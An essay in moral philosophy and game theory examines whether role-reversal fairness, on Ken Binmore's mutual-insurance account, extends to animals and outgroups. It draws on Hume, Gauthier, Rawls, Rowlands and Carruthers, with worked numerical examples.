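# Why role-reversal fairness protects only those whose position one could occupy

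## How fairness can grow out of mutual insurance

Role reversal tests a rule by asking whether one would accept it in the other party's place. Its best-known form is the Golden Rule, do as you would be done by. Many philosophers who defend the test ground it in reason or in respect for persons. A smaller group, mostly economists and game theorists, regards it as a habit that humans acquired because it helped their ancestors live together. The most ambitious theory of this kind is that of the British game theorist Ken Binmore, summarised in *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007). He argues that the habit began with foragers who insured one another against hunger by sharing their catch, and that judging a rule from someone else's place extends the thinking such a pact requires. If he is right, the origin of fairness affects whom it protects, because people insure against risks they run themselves.

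### Two foragers

Binmore imagines two people, Adam and Eve, in a time before humans hunted together. Each forages alone, and on some days one comes home with food and the other with nothing. Each is equally likely to be the lucky one, and neither can tell in advance who it will be. Some made-up numbers illustrate why they would share. Suppose a lucky day brings four portions, and each further portion matters less to someone who has already eaten, so that one portion is worth 6 to either of them, two are worth 9, three are worth 11 and four are worth 12. If both keep what they find, each has four portions on half of the days and none on the rest, which is worth 6 a day on average. If they always split the catch, each gets two portions, worth 9, every day. Sharing makes both better off because the two portions the lucky one gives away are worth only 3 to someone who already has two, but 9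 to someone who has none.

The pact works even if neither of them is kind. When they make it, each expects to be the hungry one half of the time, so each wants the hungry one to get a decent share. They bargain without knowing which position they will hold later, and Binmore calls this real ignorance a veil of uncertainty. An insurance norm is a sharing rule that people keep because each may one day need it.

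Anthropologists find such norms among living peoples. *Sedentarization and maternal childcare networks* describes cooperation among mobile hunter-gatherers as social insurance against the daily ups and downs of foraging. *Cooperation in an Uncertain World* describes an arrangement more like a contract among the Maasai, East African herders, in which individual livestock owners make limited commitments to each other and transfer animals according to need. Food sharing does not fit the insurance model perfectly, however. *Modularity of food-sharing networks minimises the risk for individual and group starvation*, a modelling paper on hunter-gatherers, notes that the elderly tend to receive more than others, and that bands often go on feeding people who take shares and give none, whom a strict insurer would drop.

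### Enforcement without a court

Adam and Eve can easily agree to the pact, but in the evening, when Adam knows that he is the lucky one, he has a reason to break it. He has 12 if he hoards and 9 if he shares, and if he were never to see Eve again, nothing in the pact would stop him from hoarding. Sharing would then not be a Nash equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which each player is doing the best he can given what the others do. Without an outside authority to enforce it, a pattern of behaviour lasts only if it is an equilibrium.

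Repeated dealings can make sharing the better choice. Suppose that Eve never again shares with a partner who has hoarded. If Adam hoards, he gains 3 tonight but loses an average of 3 on every later day they meet. He does better to share as long as, each day, the chance of meeting Eve again is more than half.

Several game theorists worked out the general result independently in the early 1950s, which is why it is called the folk theorem. If players expect to deal with one another indefinitely, care enough about the future and can see what the others do, they can sustain any pattern of conduct that gives each player at least his minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the most he can get when the others hold his payoff as low as they can. For Adam that is 6, since Eve can refuse him food but, in this example, cannot take his own. If a player gets more than his minimax payoff, the others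 can keep him to the pattern by threatening to push him down to it.

Actual foragers seldom go that far. Binmore reports that they secretly hoard food when they think they can get away with it, and that they usually share because others punish those who don't. The group first laughs at offenders, then boycotts them, and expels only those who persist.

He also illustrates the mechanism with vampire bats, which die if they go about sixty hours without blood. A bat that has fed will sometimes regurgitate blood for a hungry roostmate, related or not, and is more likely to do so for one that has helped it before. The example has held up fairly well. In *Food sharing in vampire bats*, Carter and Wilkinson (2013) fasted 20 captive bats one at a time over two years and recorded which bats fed them. Of the pairs that shared, 64% were unrelated, close to the 67% expected if bats ignored kinship, and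 past help predicted donations better than kinship did. But nobody had yet tested how a bat treats a partner that fails to return the favour, and Carter and Wilkinson conceded in *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?* that the case for reciprocity stays open until someone does. Firm evidence of strict reciprocity in other animals is also rare, according to work reviewed in *Game theory in biology*. The bats are therefore best taken as an illustration, and Binmore's claim about humans does not depend on them.

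Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, argued that if foragers watched one another closely enough for self-interest to enforce sharing, a sense of justice would have brought them no further advantage, so it is hard to explain why they evolved one. Binmore's theory contains a reply, which is that close watching explains how foragers keep to a pact but not which pact they keep. Suppose that Adam hands over only one portion on his lucky days while Eve hands over two on hers. He then averages 10 and she averages 7.5. Both averages are still above 6, so if Adam and Eve are patient enough, they can keep this pact going just as they can the equal one. The folk theorem allows many such deals. A chief could pick one, but the hunter-gatherer bands that anthropologists have studied had no chiefs. On Binmore's view, fairness is how people without a boss settle on one deal, much as the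 French have settled on driving on the right.

Fairness in this sense works within limits set by bargaining power, which is what a party can secure for itself, or inflict on others, without an agreement. No deal lasts if it leaves a party worse off than it could be without one. People use fairness to choose among the remaining deals.

### The original position

The philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi separately proposed a way to make role reversal precise. In their thought experiment, the members of a society must agree on its rules without knowing who they are, whether rich or poor, healthy or ill, clever or dull. Rawls called this condition the veil of ignorance, and the standpoint behind it the original position. Nobody there can bend the rules to suit themselves, and facts about society become personal risks. In an example from *Biases in choices about fairness*, "2%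 of society lives in poverty" becomes a 2% chance of being poor. Harsanyi supposed that each party has an equal chance of becoming anyone, and concluded that the parties would want the greatest total welfare. Rawls thought that with so much at stake they would focus on the worst outcome. In Rawls's account, as Le Pargneux (2025) explains in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, they would allow inequalities only under equal opportunity and only where these benefit the least advantaged most.

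Both men thought of themselves as followers of Kant. Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, offers a humbler reason for the appeal of their device: people recognise in it something that they already do. Guests at a dinner divide a dish that is too small for the table, usually without a word, and afterwards they agree that everyone took a fair share. Binmore's hypothesis is that they arrive at roughly the deal they would have struck behind a veil of ignorance, without going through the bargaining. The original position is then a stylised picture of norms that evolved. (The economist Robert Sugden, who commented on *The Origins of Fair Play*, which Binmore first gave as a lecture in 2006, thinks that plain conventions such as first come, first served do the work instead.)

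Binmore infers that the underlying structure of fairness is innate and that culture supplies the details. His main evidence is that hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari to Greenland, who had no contact with each other, all shared food in markedly equal shares. The inference is less certain than the observation, because these peoples all lived by foraging, and Binmore himself holds that a society's rules change along with its economy. Similar circumstances might therefore have produced similar rules even if the structure of fairness is not innate.

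Some laboratory evidence supports the narrower idea that people think about risks to themselves and shares for others in the same way. *Economics of the community mechanism* describes an experiment in which Kameda and colleagues asked participants to divide payoffs among three other people and to choose lotteries for themselves. Those who gave priority to the worst-off person also tended to pick the lottery with the highest minimum prize, though no one had told them to imagine a veil of ignorance. Binmore's account predicts this kind of correlation, but the correlation does not show that mutual insurance came before fairness.

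### A real chance and a pretended one

Behind the veil of uncertainty, Adam may really become the unlucky one. He will be hungry on about half of his days, and a pact that treats the hungry well will feed him then. Hunger is an occupiable position for him, meaning a situation he has a real chance of being in. Behind the veil of ignorance, he only pretends that he might be Eve. He knows that he is Adam, and Binmore says it is physically impossible for him to become Eve, so he will never be in her position when a rule treats her badly. Self-interest therefore explains why Adam keeps an insurance norm, but it does not by itself explain why he should care what he would have agreed to in the original position.

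Binmore links mutual insurance to fairness through the family. A forager who plans ahead already averages over the lucky and unlucky people he might become. Relatives also count one another's welfare, discounted by kinship. Under Hamilton's rule in biology, natural selection favours animals that weigh a full cousin's reproductive success at one-eighth of their own. Both calculations are weighted averages, so Binmore argues that a person needs only to replace one of his possible future selves with someone else to operate the original position. He says his account of how this habit later spread to strangers, whom people may at first have treated as kin by mistake, is a guess.

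Fair treatment can depend on real ignorance, as an experiment on wild banded mongooses shows. Several females in a group give birth on the same morning in a shared den, and afterwards the adults seem unable to tell whose pups are whose. Marshall, Johnstone and colleagues (2021), in *A veil of ignorance can promote fairness in a mammal society*, gave half of the pregnant females in each of seven groups 50 grams of cooked egg a day. The fed mothers bore heavier pups, at an estimated 165 grams against 142 for those of the unfed mothers. They then gave their extra care to the unfed mothers' smaller pups, and by the age of two to three months the difference in weight had disappeared. On the rare occasions when females can tell, for instance because a litter is born at a different time from the others, they kill pups that are not their own.

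The paper's title refers to a veil of ignorance, but the mongoose mothers really do not know which pups are their own, so their case belongs with the foragers'. Kinship does not explain the result. In the paper's model, mothers who knew their own pups would swap them only at a relatedness of about 0.7, and the median among these females was 0.24. Ignorance does not always favour the weak, since larger pups get more care in litters that the researchers left alone, and the model predicts this wherever the mothers are in similar condition. The runts benefited because some mothers had become much better able to provide extra care.

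### Weighing one person's gains against another's

To use the original position, people must be able to judge whether they would rather be Eve in one situation or Adam in another. Binmore, following Harsanyi, calls such judgements empathetic preferences. In *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy*, Ślepowroński repeats his example of someone who would rather be Eve with a fig leaf, knowing that she is modest, than Adam with an apple, knowing that he likes apples and does not mind being naked. People can have such a preference without caring about Eve, because it requires only the ability to see her situation with her tastes. Binmore distinguishes this from sympathy, which means treating her wishes as one's own.

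Harsanyi showed that under mild conditions a person's empathetic preferences come down to a rate of exchange between Adam's units of welfare and Eve's. Binmore expresses the rate by giving each person a positive number, a social index. Where no outside authority enforces deals, which he takes to have been the condition of early humans, he argues that people who use the original position arrive at the deal for which

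(Adam's gain from the deal) ÷ (Adam's index) = (Eve's gain from the deal) ÷ (Eve's index).

A person with a larger index gets a larger share. In the foragers' case, both start from 6. An equal split gives each a gain of 3, which is fair if their indices are equal. The lopsided pact gives Adam a gain of 4 and Eve a gain of 1.5, which is just as fair, in this sense, in a society that gives Adam an index of 8 and Eve an index of 3.

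What counts as a fair deal therefore depends on where the indices come from. Binmore thinks that within the family they follow kinship. Outside it, people pick them up by imitating those they admire, and they vary with the society and the occasion. His example is a poor relation at an eighteenth-century table, whom the company would not have forgiven for taking too large a helping. He also expects the indices to drift over time until the fair deal matches the one that two rational people would reach by hard bargaining, each using whatever power they have. Someone whose index is near zero gets almost nothing, even though everyone else can sincerely call the deal fair.

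Binmore says that insiders punish one another lightly because the next offender may be oneself or a friend. Any ruler may be overthrown, for example, and Napoleon's captors only exiled him to Elba. Comfortable people never expect to steal a pizza, and they put up with a Californian law that imposes very long sentences for a third offence. Ruin could still drive a comfortable voter to steal food, but no misfortune could put him in the position of a hen. If people learned fairness from pacts with those whose misfortunes they might share, it is unclear what protection it gives to beings whose place they could never take.

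## The case that fairness stops at those one could become

The reasoning that leaves the hen out has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People accept a sharing rule that costs them something because they may one day need it themselves.
2. The less likely people are to need a rule, the less they will give up for it, and people who are certain never to need it will give up nothing.
3. Role reversal grew out of such rules and gets its hold on people in the same way, so it moves them only where they might really end up in the other party's place.
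4. No human has any chance of becoming an animal, and members of a secure group have little or no chance of joining some outgroups.
5. Fairness therefore gives humans no reason to protect animals, and gives secure groups little or no reason to protect those outgroups.

One can use the argument to explain why humans neglect animals and some outgroups, or to claim that humans owe them no fairness. The claim about duty also requires the premise that a norm's origin settles what people owe, and Binmore does not supply that premise. He calls his theory descriptive and says that neither he nor anyone else has a source of moral authority.

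The first premise fits most of what anthropologists report about foragers. Some bands keep feeding people who never give anything back, but this does little to weaken the argument, because its conclusion is only about the protection that fairness provides. The second and third premises need more testing.

### What a chance of needing the rule is worth

Some numbers, made up purely as an illustration, show how the second premise works. One of two people has 10 units of food and the other has none. Food is worth the square root of its amount to whoever eats it, so 1 unit is worth 1, 4 units are worth 2 and 9 units are worth 3. A voter must choose a rule that transfers t units from the person who has food to the person who has none. Her chance of being the one with nothing is q. If everyone will keep the rule, it is worth on average

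(1 − q) × √(10 − t) + q × √t

to her. She will want t to rise until the next scrap of food costs her as much, in case she is the one who has it, as it brings her in case she is the one who needs it. That happens when (1 − q) ÷ √(10 − t) = q ÷ √t, and solving for t gives

t = 10q² ÷ (q² + (1 − q)²).

With an even chance of going hungry, she votes for an equal split. With one chance in four she votes to transfer 1 unit, with one in ten about 0.12 units, and with no chance she votes to transfer nothing. The table also shows how two other voters would choose. One values food by its logarithm, which makes the first few units matter more. The other considers only the worst that could happen to her, as Rawls thought people would in the original position.

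| Chance of being the one with nothing (q) | Square root | Logarithm | Worst case only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The more a voter fears hunger, the more slowly the transfer shrinks as her chance of going hungry falls. For the most fearful voter, it does not shrink at all until that chance reaches zero, at which point all three vote for no transfer.

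The example exaggerates how common hunger is, because it has only two people and one of them is always hungry. Suppose instead that ten people forage, and that each day one of them comes home with nothing and the others with 10 units each. If each has an equal one in ten chance of going hungry, each would vote to give up 1 unit on a lucky day, because nine such gifts leave all ten with 9. Now suppose that one member's chance is only one in a hundred, although somebody still goes hungry every day. She would vote for a gift of less than 0.01 units from each lucky forager, which would leave the hungry one with about 0.08. People can therefore insure one another fully against a rare misfortune that threatens them all equally, but they vote for little or no insurance against one that mostly strikes others.

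A veil of ignorance changes the vote by changing q, the voter's chance of becoming the one with nothing. If the voter is a farmer and the one with nothing is a hen, q is 0 and he votes for no transfer. Harsanyi's assumption of an equal chance of being anyone sets q at 0.5 when there are two parties, which raises the farmer's vote from 0 to 5. But his actual chance of becoming the hen is still 0, so self-interest gives him no reason to use 0.5.

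The formula gives only the transfer each person would vote for. A voter with one chance in ten of going hungry wants to transfer 0.12 units, but the other person then has nine chances in ten and wants a transfer of 9.88. They agree only if q is 0.5, as it was for Adam and Eve. Otherwise they have to bargain, and the result depends partly on what each can do to the other.

### How far a habit can spread

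The third premise is that a habit that began as insurance stays within the limits of insurance. But Binmore's own theory requires the habit to have exceeded those limits, since he guesses that it spread from relatives to strangers by mistake. Most such mistakes should die out, because conduct that is an equilibrium among relatives is usually not an equilibrium among strangers. A few survive because the conduct happens to be an equilibrium among strangers too.

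Strangers can benefit from such a mistake. If Adam treats Eve as he would a sister and she responds in kind, both do better, and the habit can last even though Adam will never be Eve. But Eve has to be able to reciprocate. A farmer who treated a hen as an honorary cousin would get nothing in return that he could not have taken anyway, so on Binmore's reasoning his habit should normally die out. The hen therefore stays outside fairness because she cannot reciprocate, which would be true even if people could turn into hens. This is a different reason from the one in the third premise.

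The fourth premise is exactly true of other species but only roughly true of most outgroups. A prosperous citizen can become poor or a refugee, but can hardly become a member of another race. Whether a small chance of joining an outgroup matters depends on the voter. The table shows that a voter who values food by the square root of its amount nearly ignores a chance of one in ten, while one who looks only at the worst case treats it like an even chance. The insurance account therefore predicts different treatment for different outgroups, rather than indifference towards all of them.

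### Hume's powerless creatures

An older version of the argument, which does not mention insurance, comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, he claims that justice, by which he mainly means respect for property, arises only because it is useful to society. He defends the claim by describing circumstances in which justice lapses because keeping it would no longer do any good. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, or if people cared for every stranger as much as for themselves, nobody would bother to call anything their own. After a shipwreck, survivors may grab whatever will save them, whoever owned it. An honest man who falls among ruffians may arm himself with anybody's sword, and a nation at war may drop the rules of war if its enemy follows none.

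Hume then imagines a rational species living among humans, so weak in body and mind that it could never resist them or make them feel the effects of its resentment. What he calls the laws of humanity would bind humans to treat these creatures gently, but humans would owe them no justice. The creatures could own nothing, since "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". The two kinds also could not form a society, because in his view a society requires a degree of equality.

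Hume applies this to three groups and reaches different verdicts. He says animals are plainly in this situation. He leaves it to others to decide how far they can reason, but this doesn't affect his argument, because the imagined creatures are rational and still have no claim to justice. He writes that the great superiority of Europeans over the people he calls "barbarous Indians" "tempted us to imagine ourselves" in the same position towards them, and that Europeans then threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. His wording suggests that he thought the Europeans were wrong, although he took their superiority for granted. In many nations, he says, men have reduced women to something like slavery and deny them property, and are strong enough to keep doing so if they stick together. But women usually break up the men's alliance by charm and persuasion, and so come to share in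 the rights of society. Hume thus explains women's rights by the influence that women have.

Scholars disagree about who else might be among Hume's creatures. *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac 2015) treats rough equality of power as one of Hume's conditions for justice, along with moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness, and surveys the dispute. Martha Nussbaum thinks Hume's criteria exclude people with physical and mental disabilities, as well as women and animals. Simon Hope replies that Hume speaks of a separate species, and that humans depend on one another too much for such a great imbalance of power to arise among them. Hope's reading fits Hume's text better, but it does not completely answer Nussbaum, because some people are unable to resist anyone.

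Brian Barry, whom Zagorac also cites, pointed out that humans would be the weak creatures if they met a species with much better technology. He thought that on Hume's principles justice would then lapse even among humans. That seems too strong, since humans could still help and hurt one another and so would still have some use for rules.

Hume also uses his theory to explain how justice spreads. Rules begin within the family, and when several families join to form a society, the rules extend to the whole society but no further. If separate societies start to deal with each other for mutual advantage, the rules widen again, in proportion to the strength of the connection. Justice can therefore extend to foreigners even if nobody could become one, as long as they are worth dealing with.

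### Gauthier and mutual benefit

The philosopher David Gauthier developed a similar idea into a theory of rational choice in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He asked when people who care only about getting what they want would do well to accept moral limits. According to Koons (1994), Gauthier requires that everyone do worse if all behave unjustly than if all behave justly. He also requires that people be at least "translucent", meaning that each has a reasonably good chance of telling what sort of decision-maker the other is. When both conditions hold, Gauthier argues, people do better as "constrained maximizers", who keep to fair terms with others disposed to do the same.

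He judges fairness by each party's relative benefit, which is its gain as a share of the most it could have gained from the arrangement. The fair deal is the one that makes the smallest relative benefit as large as possible.

The Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, shows why translucency matters. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs Binmore uses, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose that half the population are constrained maximizers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other with probability p and cooperate, and otherwise both defect. When one meets an ordinary maximizer, the constrained player mistakes the other for a constrained maximizer with probability r, cooperates and gets 0. Constrained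 players then average 1 + p/2 − r/2, and ordinary ones average 1 + r. Constrained players do better only if p is more than three times r.

Gauthier's bargainers know who they are and what they can offer. They run no risk of changing places with one another and do not have to pretend that they do. They leave out beings whom self-interested people would not gain by including. Animals, fetuses, small children and people in a coma cannot expressly consent, but Eggers explains in *A challenge to contractarianism* that this does not by itself exclude them, because the agreement in theories like Gauthier's is purely hypothetical.

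According to Wikipedia's article on *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier accepts that cooperation can benefit everyone only among beings whose abilities are roughly equal or complementary, and that moral constraints will therefore not protect horses. A horse is useful, but its owner can get its work without its agreement, so he would only lose by accepting limits on how he treats it. On Gauthier's theory, a person from whom others have nothing to gain and nothing to fear has no better claim to protection than the horse, unless someone happens to care about that person.

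### How power enters the fair result

Binmore calls Hume his philosophical hero and, like Hume, gives power a central part in fairness. He explains this with the statue of Justice, whose blindfold stands for the veil of ignorance and whose scales stand for comparisons between one person's welfare and another's. Moral philosophers tend to forget her sword, he says, but justice would be a utopian fancy without some exercise of power on its behalf. He thinks fairness evolved to balance power and does not replace it.

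Ślepowroński uses a game from Binmore's *Natural Justice* (2005) to examine how this affects the fair result. Adam and Eve want to meet in one of ten places, which they value differently. If they fail to meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. The table shows each player's gain over not meeting for four of the places.

| Place | Adam's payoff | Eve's payoff | Adam's gain | Eve's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
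| 6 | 28 | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| 7 | 34 | 22 | 30 | 20 |
| 8 | 40 | 18 | 36 | 16 |
| 9 | 44 | 8 | 40 | 6 |

Fair gains are proportional to the social indices, so the fair place is 6 if Adam and Eve have equal indices. It is place 7 if Adam's index is 3 and Eve's is 2, place 8 if they are 9 and 4, and place 9 if they are 20 and 3, where Adam gains almost seven times as much as Eve. Two rational players with equal bargaining power would also end up at place 7 by hard bargaining alone. Binmore expects the indices to drift until fairness matches hard bargaining, so on his account a couple who began by meeting at place 6 would eventually think place 7 fair.

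Power also enters through what each player gets if there is no deal. Suppose Adam could get 24 instead of 4 without meeting Eve, and their indices are equal. The fair place is then 8, where each gains 16. If Adam could force Eve to go to place 10, where he gets 46 and she gets nothing, no other place on the list would be better for him, so there would be no deal to which fairness could apply. Hume's powerless creatures are in Eve's position in this last case.

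Ślepowroński objects that this defeats the purpose of the original position, which Binmore borrowed from Rawls. Rawls designed it to keep status and luck from shaping the rules. The people behind his veil are essentially alike, so unequal shares among them would be arbitrary. In Binmore's version, they bring in standards of comparison partly shaped by their society's existing power structure, and the resulting "egalitarian" deal may have little to do with equality. Ślepowroński also worries that people who learn where their sense of fairness comes from may stop trusting it. He adds that if local groups settle matters by their own ideas of fairness, their members need basic rights, such as the right to leave, to keep local customs from hardening into something like caste.

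Binmore's account survives this criticism as a description of how people reason, because he never claimed that the indices were just. He asks what anyone would have gained by calling for the abolition of slavery in classical times, when even Aristotle thought barbarians were natural slaves. The criticism does count against using the theory to decide what outsiders are owed, because the result depends on the standing that a society already gives them.

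### Three conditions that the authors run together

The premises at the start of this section concern one reason fairness might not extend to someone, which is that others have no real chance of changing places with them. Hume, Gauthier and Binmore rely on two further conditions, and someone can meet some of these three conditions without meeting all of them.

The insurance vote depends on a real chance of changing places. Without that chance, q is 0, however strong or useful the other party may be. But a voter could end up in a position without power. Anyone may one day develop dementia and be unable to reward good care or punish neglect, so a healthy voter who knows this has a selfish reason to support rules that protect people with dementia.

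The ability to repay or retaliate can keep terms fair even between parties who are certain that neither will ever become the other. Two peoples who trade across a border, for example, may keep fair terms because each can withdraw or hit back. In a passage of his *Treatise of Human Nature* that Binmore quotes, Hume says that he learns to do another person a service without any real kindness because he foresees a service in return. He knows that the other person, once helped, will foresee the consequences of refusing. Both people in this exchange have something to offer, and neither needs to imagine being the other.

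People can use whatever power they have only when they can observe how others behave. The foragers Binmore describes watch one another enviously. In some bands, a person may grab food from someone who seems to have too much, and the owner can do nothing about it if the others agree. Antwerp's diamond dealers hand one another stones to examine without written contracts, and a dealer suspected of cheating is shut out of the market from then on. When nobody can see what others do, even equals who might change places have little reason to keep a pact.

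| | Real chance of changing places | Ability to repay or retaliate | Conduct that others can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binmore on why foragers agree to share | Essential | Not the motive | Not the motive |
| Binmore on why they keep to the agreement | Not needed | Essential | Essential: others must see what a person does |
| Hume on who is owed justice | Not mentioned | Essential | Taken for granted |
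| Gauthier on when morality is rational | Not needed | Essential, as mutual benefit | Essential: others must see what a person is disposed to do |

Gauthier's players must be able to read each other's dispositions, and if they can, they benefit from cooperating even in a single meeting. Binmore considers cooperation in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma irrational. His players only have to see what others have done, but they must expect to meet again.

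Of the three, only Binmore relies on a real chance of changing places, and he uses it to explain why people first agreed to share. In his theory, power and observation keep the agreement going, so the theory does not support the fifth step as it stands. It lets fairness extend to strangers one could never become, provided that they can repay or retaliate and that each side can see what the other does. Hume and Gauthier allow the same. Reasoning from the chance of changing places and reasoning from power can give opposite answers about the helpless. The insurance vote protects people with dementia because the voter may develop it, while the tests of Hume and Gauthier, applied to those people as they now are, give them no claim to justice. Animals cannot settle which condition matters, because no human could take a hen's place and a hen cannot retaliate against anyone who mistreats her.

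## The case for imagining oneself an animal or an outsider

Fairness between humans seldom depends on a real chance of changing places. One of Binmore's examples of everyday fairness is how far each person should move when a woman with a load of shopping meets a teenage boy in a narrow corridor. The boy may carry heavy bags one day, but he will never become the woman. If people could reverse roles only with those they might become, he could not do it here, and Adam could not do it with Eve. Anyone who accepts role reversal between humans therefore already accepts a pretence, and needs some other reason to refuse it with a hen.

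Binmore thinks the pretence is modest, because people already want different things, and even show a different character, when they are tired and hungry than when they are rested and fed. But insurance does not explain why people kept putting themselves in the place of those they could never become.

### How a rule spreads by mistake

Binmore's explanation starts from the philosopher Peter Singer's idea, in *The Expanding Circle*, that the group to which people apply moral rules can widen. Jesus, for instance, tried to widen it by counting everyone as a neighbour to be loved. Binmore guesses that the group can also widen by mistake, when people treat strangers as kin or a single meeting as the first of many. He suggests that the first outsiders to benefit had joined a clan by marriage or adoption. Their hosts had dealt regularly only with relatives, so they treated the newcomers as honorary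 kin.

Whether the error lasts depends on how the outsiders respond. Suppose the family habit is simply to cooperate. In Binmore's Prisoner's Dilemma, strangers who meet only once always do better by defecting, so the habit dies out.

A habit of trust that begins by mistake can survive in another of his examples, the Stag Hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either may slip off to catch a hare. Each gets 4 if both stay and 2 if both slip off. If only one slips off, he gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose that a fraction p of strangers have the habit of staying. A hunter who stays then averages 4p, and one who slips off averages 3p + 2(1 − p), so staying gives a higher average once p is above two-thirds. The habit can therefore last in this game only if most people make the same mistake.

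A hen cannot be a partner in either game, but her owner's neighbours can. If most farmers shun anyone who mistreats his animals, each farmer does better to treat his own well, and the rule can last even though the hens do nothing in return. The folk theorem permits both this rule and one that ignores hens, so it gives no reason to expect either.

Binmore compares using moral rules where they do not fit to the behaviour of a baby jackdaw that the zoologist Konrad Lorenz saw going through the motions of taking a bath on a marble-topped table. Someone who asks how he would like to be a hen may be doing much the same. But on Binmore's account, the first person who treated a stranger as a brother was also doing this, so the comparison does not show that asking about the hen is wrong.

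### Hiding species behind the veil

Some philosophers have argued on moral grounds for imagining oneself an animal. Rawls's parties do not know whether they will be clever, because they might otherwise favour the clever. In *Of Beasts, Persons, and the Original Position* (1979), Donald VanDeVeer asked why they should then know that they will be able to reason about morality. He proposed a modified original position for settling conflicts fairly among all creatures that can feel.

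Rowlands (1997), in *Contractarianism and Animal Rights*, challenged the common view that theories based on an imagined agreement cannot give animals moral standing. His book *Animal Rights* (2009) gives the argument in full. The first three steps, he says, are Rawls's own:

1. People are not morally entitled to the benefits of a trait that they have done nothing to earn.
2. Nobody earns their class, sex or race. Most people in liberal societies accept this, which is why they believe in equal opportunity.
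3. Nobody earns their natural talents either, so a high IQ gives no better claim to a larger share than a rich father does.
4. Nobody earns their species or their ability to reason.
5. The veil of ignorance should hide unearned traits, so it should hide these too.

For most outgroups, the second step is enough. A white voter cannot become black, but few people today would say he may therefore ignore how a rule looks from a black person's position. The argument is controversial because of its fourth step.

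One might object that people do earn their rationality, since they can work at reasoning well. Rowlands answers with Rawls's comparison to a circle, in which some points lie nearer the centre than others but all are equally inside. Similarly, some people reason better than others, but nobody thinks they have more rights. Rights could depend on being able to reason at all, but nobody chooses to have that ability.

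Rowlands illustrates the wider veil with a soul between two lives. God lets it choose the moral rules of the world it is about to enter, but will not say who or what it will be there. It must consider that it may come back as a human or as one of the animals that humans eat. Rowlands argues that if humans gave up meat, most could stay healthy and would lose only some pleasures of taste. The animals now lose their lives, usually after living in appalling conditions.

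The soul chooses alone, so animals need no bargaining power to get good terms. Rowlands contrasts this with the tradition of the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in which an agreement binds people because keeping it benefits them. Gauthier belongs to that tradition. Rowlands instead follows Kant and uses the imagined agreement to work out what people's existing principle that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration commits them to.

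### What Rawls said about animals

Rawls did not take the fourth step. In passages of *A Theory of Justice* that Rowlands quotes, Rawls says that moral persons, those who can have a plan of life and a sense of justice, are entitled to equal justice. Having these abilities is sufficient for this entitlement, but he leaves open whether it is necessary. Three times he suggests that his principles do not cover animals, hedging each time with phrases such as "presumably" and "or so it is generally believed". He adds that animals certainly have some protection.

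Rowlands concludes that Rawls was repeating common opinion without testing it against his own theory. He blames an assumption Rawls kept from Hobbes, that the parties must be roughly equal in power, which makes no sense if one person can choose alone. Rawls's hedges suggest that he did not think he had proved the exclusion, but all three remarks favor it.

Svolba (2016), in *Is there a Rawlsian Argument for Animal Rights?*, objects that Rowlands depends on a non-standard interpretation of the veil. Whether this objection succeeds depends largely on the veil's purpose. Rawls says that the veil stops people from designing principles to favour their own condition. People who know they are human can design principles that favour humans at the expense of animals, which supports Rowlands. But if the veil is only meant to make terms fair among the people who agree to them, it need not hide their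 species, since they are all human and none of them can use that knowledge against another.

### Whether the rules protect only those who can choose them

Rowlands makes the moral claim that people should choose rules as if they did not know their species. That claim is separate from the prediction that people who are used to reversing roles will come to protect animals, and an objection can refute either one without affecting the other.

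In *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of his book *The Animals Issue*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers opposes the moral claim. He regards morality as a set of rules that rational agents would choose, mostly from self-interest, to govern their dealings with one another, so only rational agents would have rights of their own. Some of the parties could speak for animals, as a lawyer might speak for a dog in a dispute over its dead owner's will, but he objects that there would then be no good reason to refuse representatives to plants, mountains and ancient buildings. He adds that the theory would become circular, because the parties would need to believe that animals count before they chose the rules that say so.

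Rowlands's argument does not need representatives for animals, because a chooser who does not know his species will protect them for his own sake. Rowlands also points out that rules can protect more than the people who make them. Someone who writes a will must be of sound mind, for instance, but the heirs need not be. Carruthers accepts that people could set aside their rationality while they reason about rules, just as they can set aside their sex, but he rejects the wider veil because of his view of what morality is and why people care about it.

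That view leaves him with a problem about humans who cannot reason. He considers the answer that rational people would protect the senile as insurance, because they may become senile themselves, but he rejects it for two reasons. First, many people say they would rather be killed quickly if they became senile. Second, he doubts that a person survives such a change, since the senile human being would have none of the same beliefs, desires or memories. If he is right about this, dementia is not a position a healthy voter could come to occupy, and the voter has no selfish reason to insure against it.

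Carruthers gives other arguments for extending rights to all humans. Rules that denied rights to some humans would invite people to deny them to others and abuse them, while the line between humans and other animals is sharp. Parents also could not live by a rule that left their children unprotected. On these arguments, however, humans who cannot reason have rights because granting them keeps society safe and stable for those who can.

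Carruthers tests his theory on Astrid, an astronaut who has left the solar system for good with a cat and the Mona Lisa. She is bored and could use either as a dartboard. Nobody would ever know, so neither act could be wrong because it upset other people. He is willing to say that she may throw darts at the painting, but he agrees that it would be wrong to throw them at the cat, and that people's concern for animals cannot explain why. He proposes to reconcile this with his theory later in the book. Rowlands can explain directly why it is wrong, since nobody who might turn out to be the cat would allow it.

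### Whether anyone could have been a pig

A more abstract objection is that no human could have been a pig, so it makes no sense to ask what rules one would want if one were. Rowlands agrees that he could not have been a dog. But he could not have been a woman either, or a man with different parents. Such a person would have a different body, brain and memories, and the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that nobody could have had parents other than their own. If the objection worked, it would also rule out role reversal between Adam and Eve.

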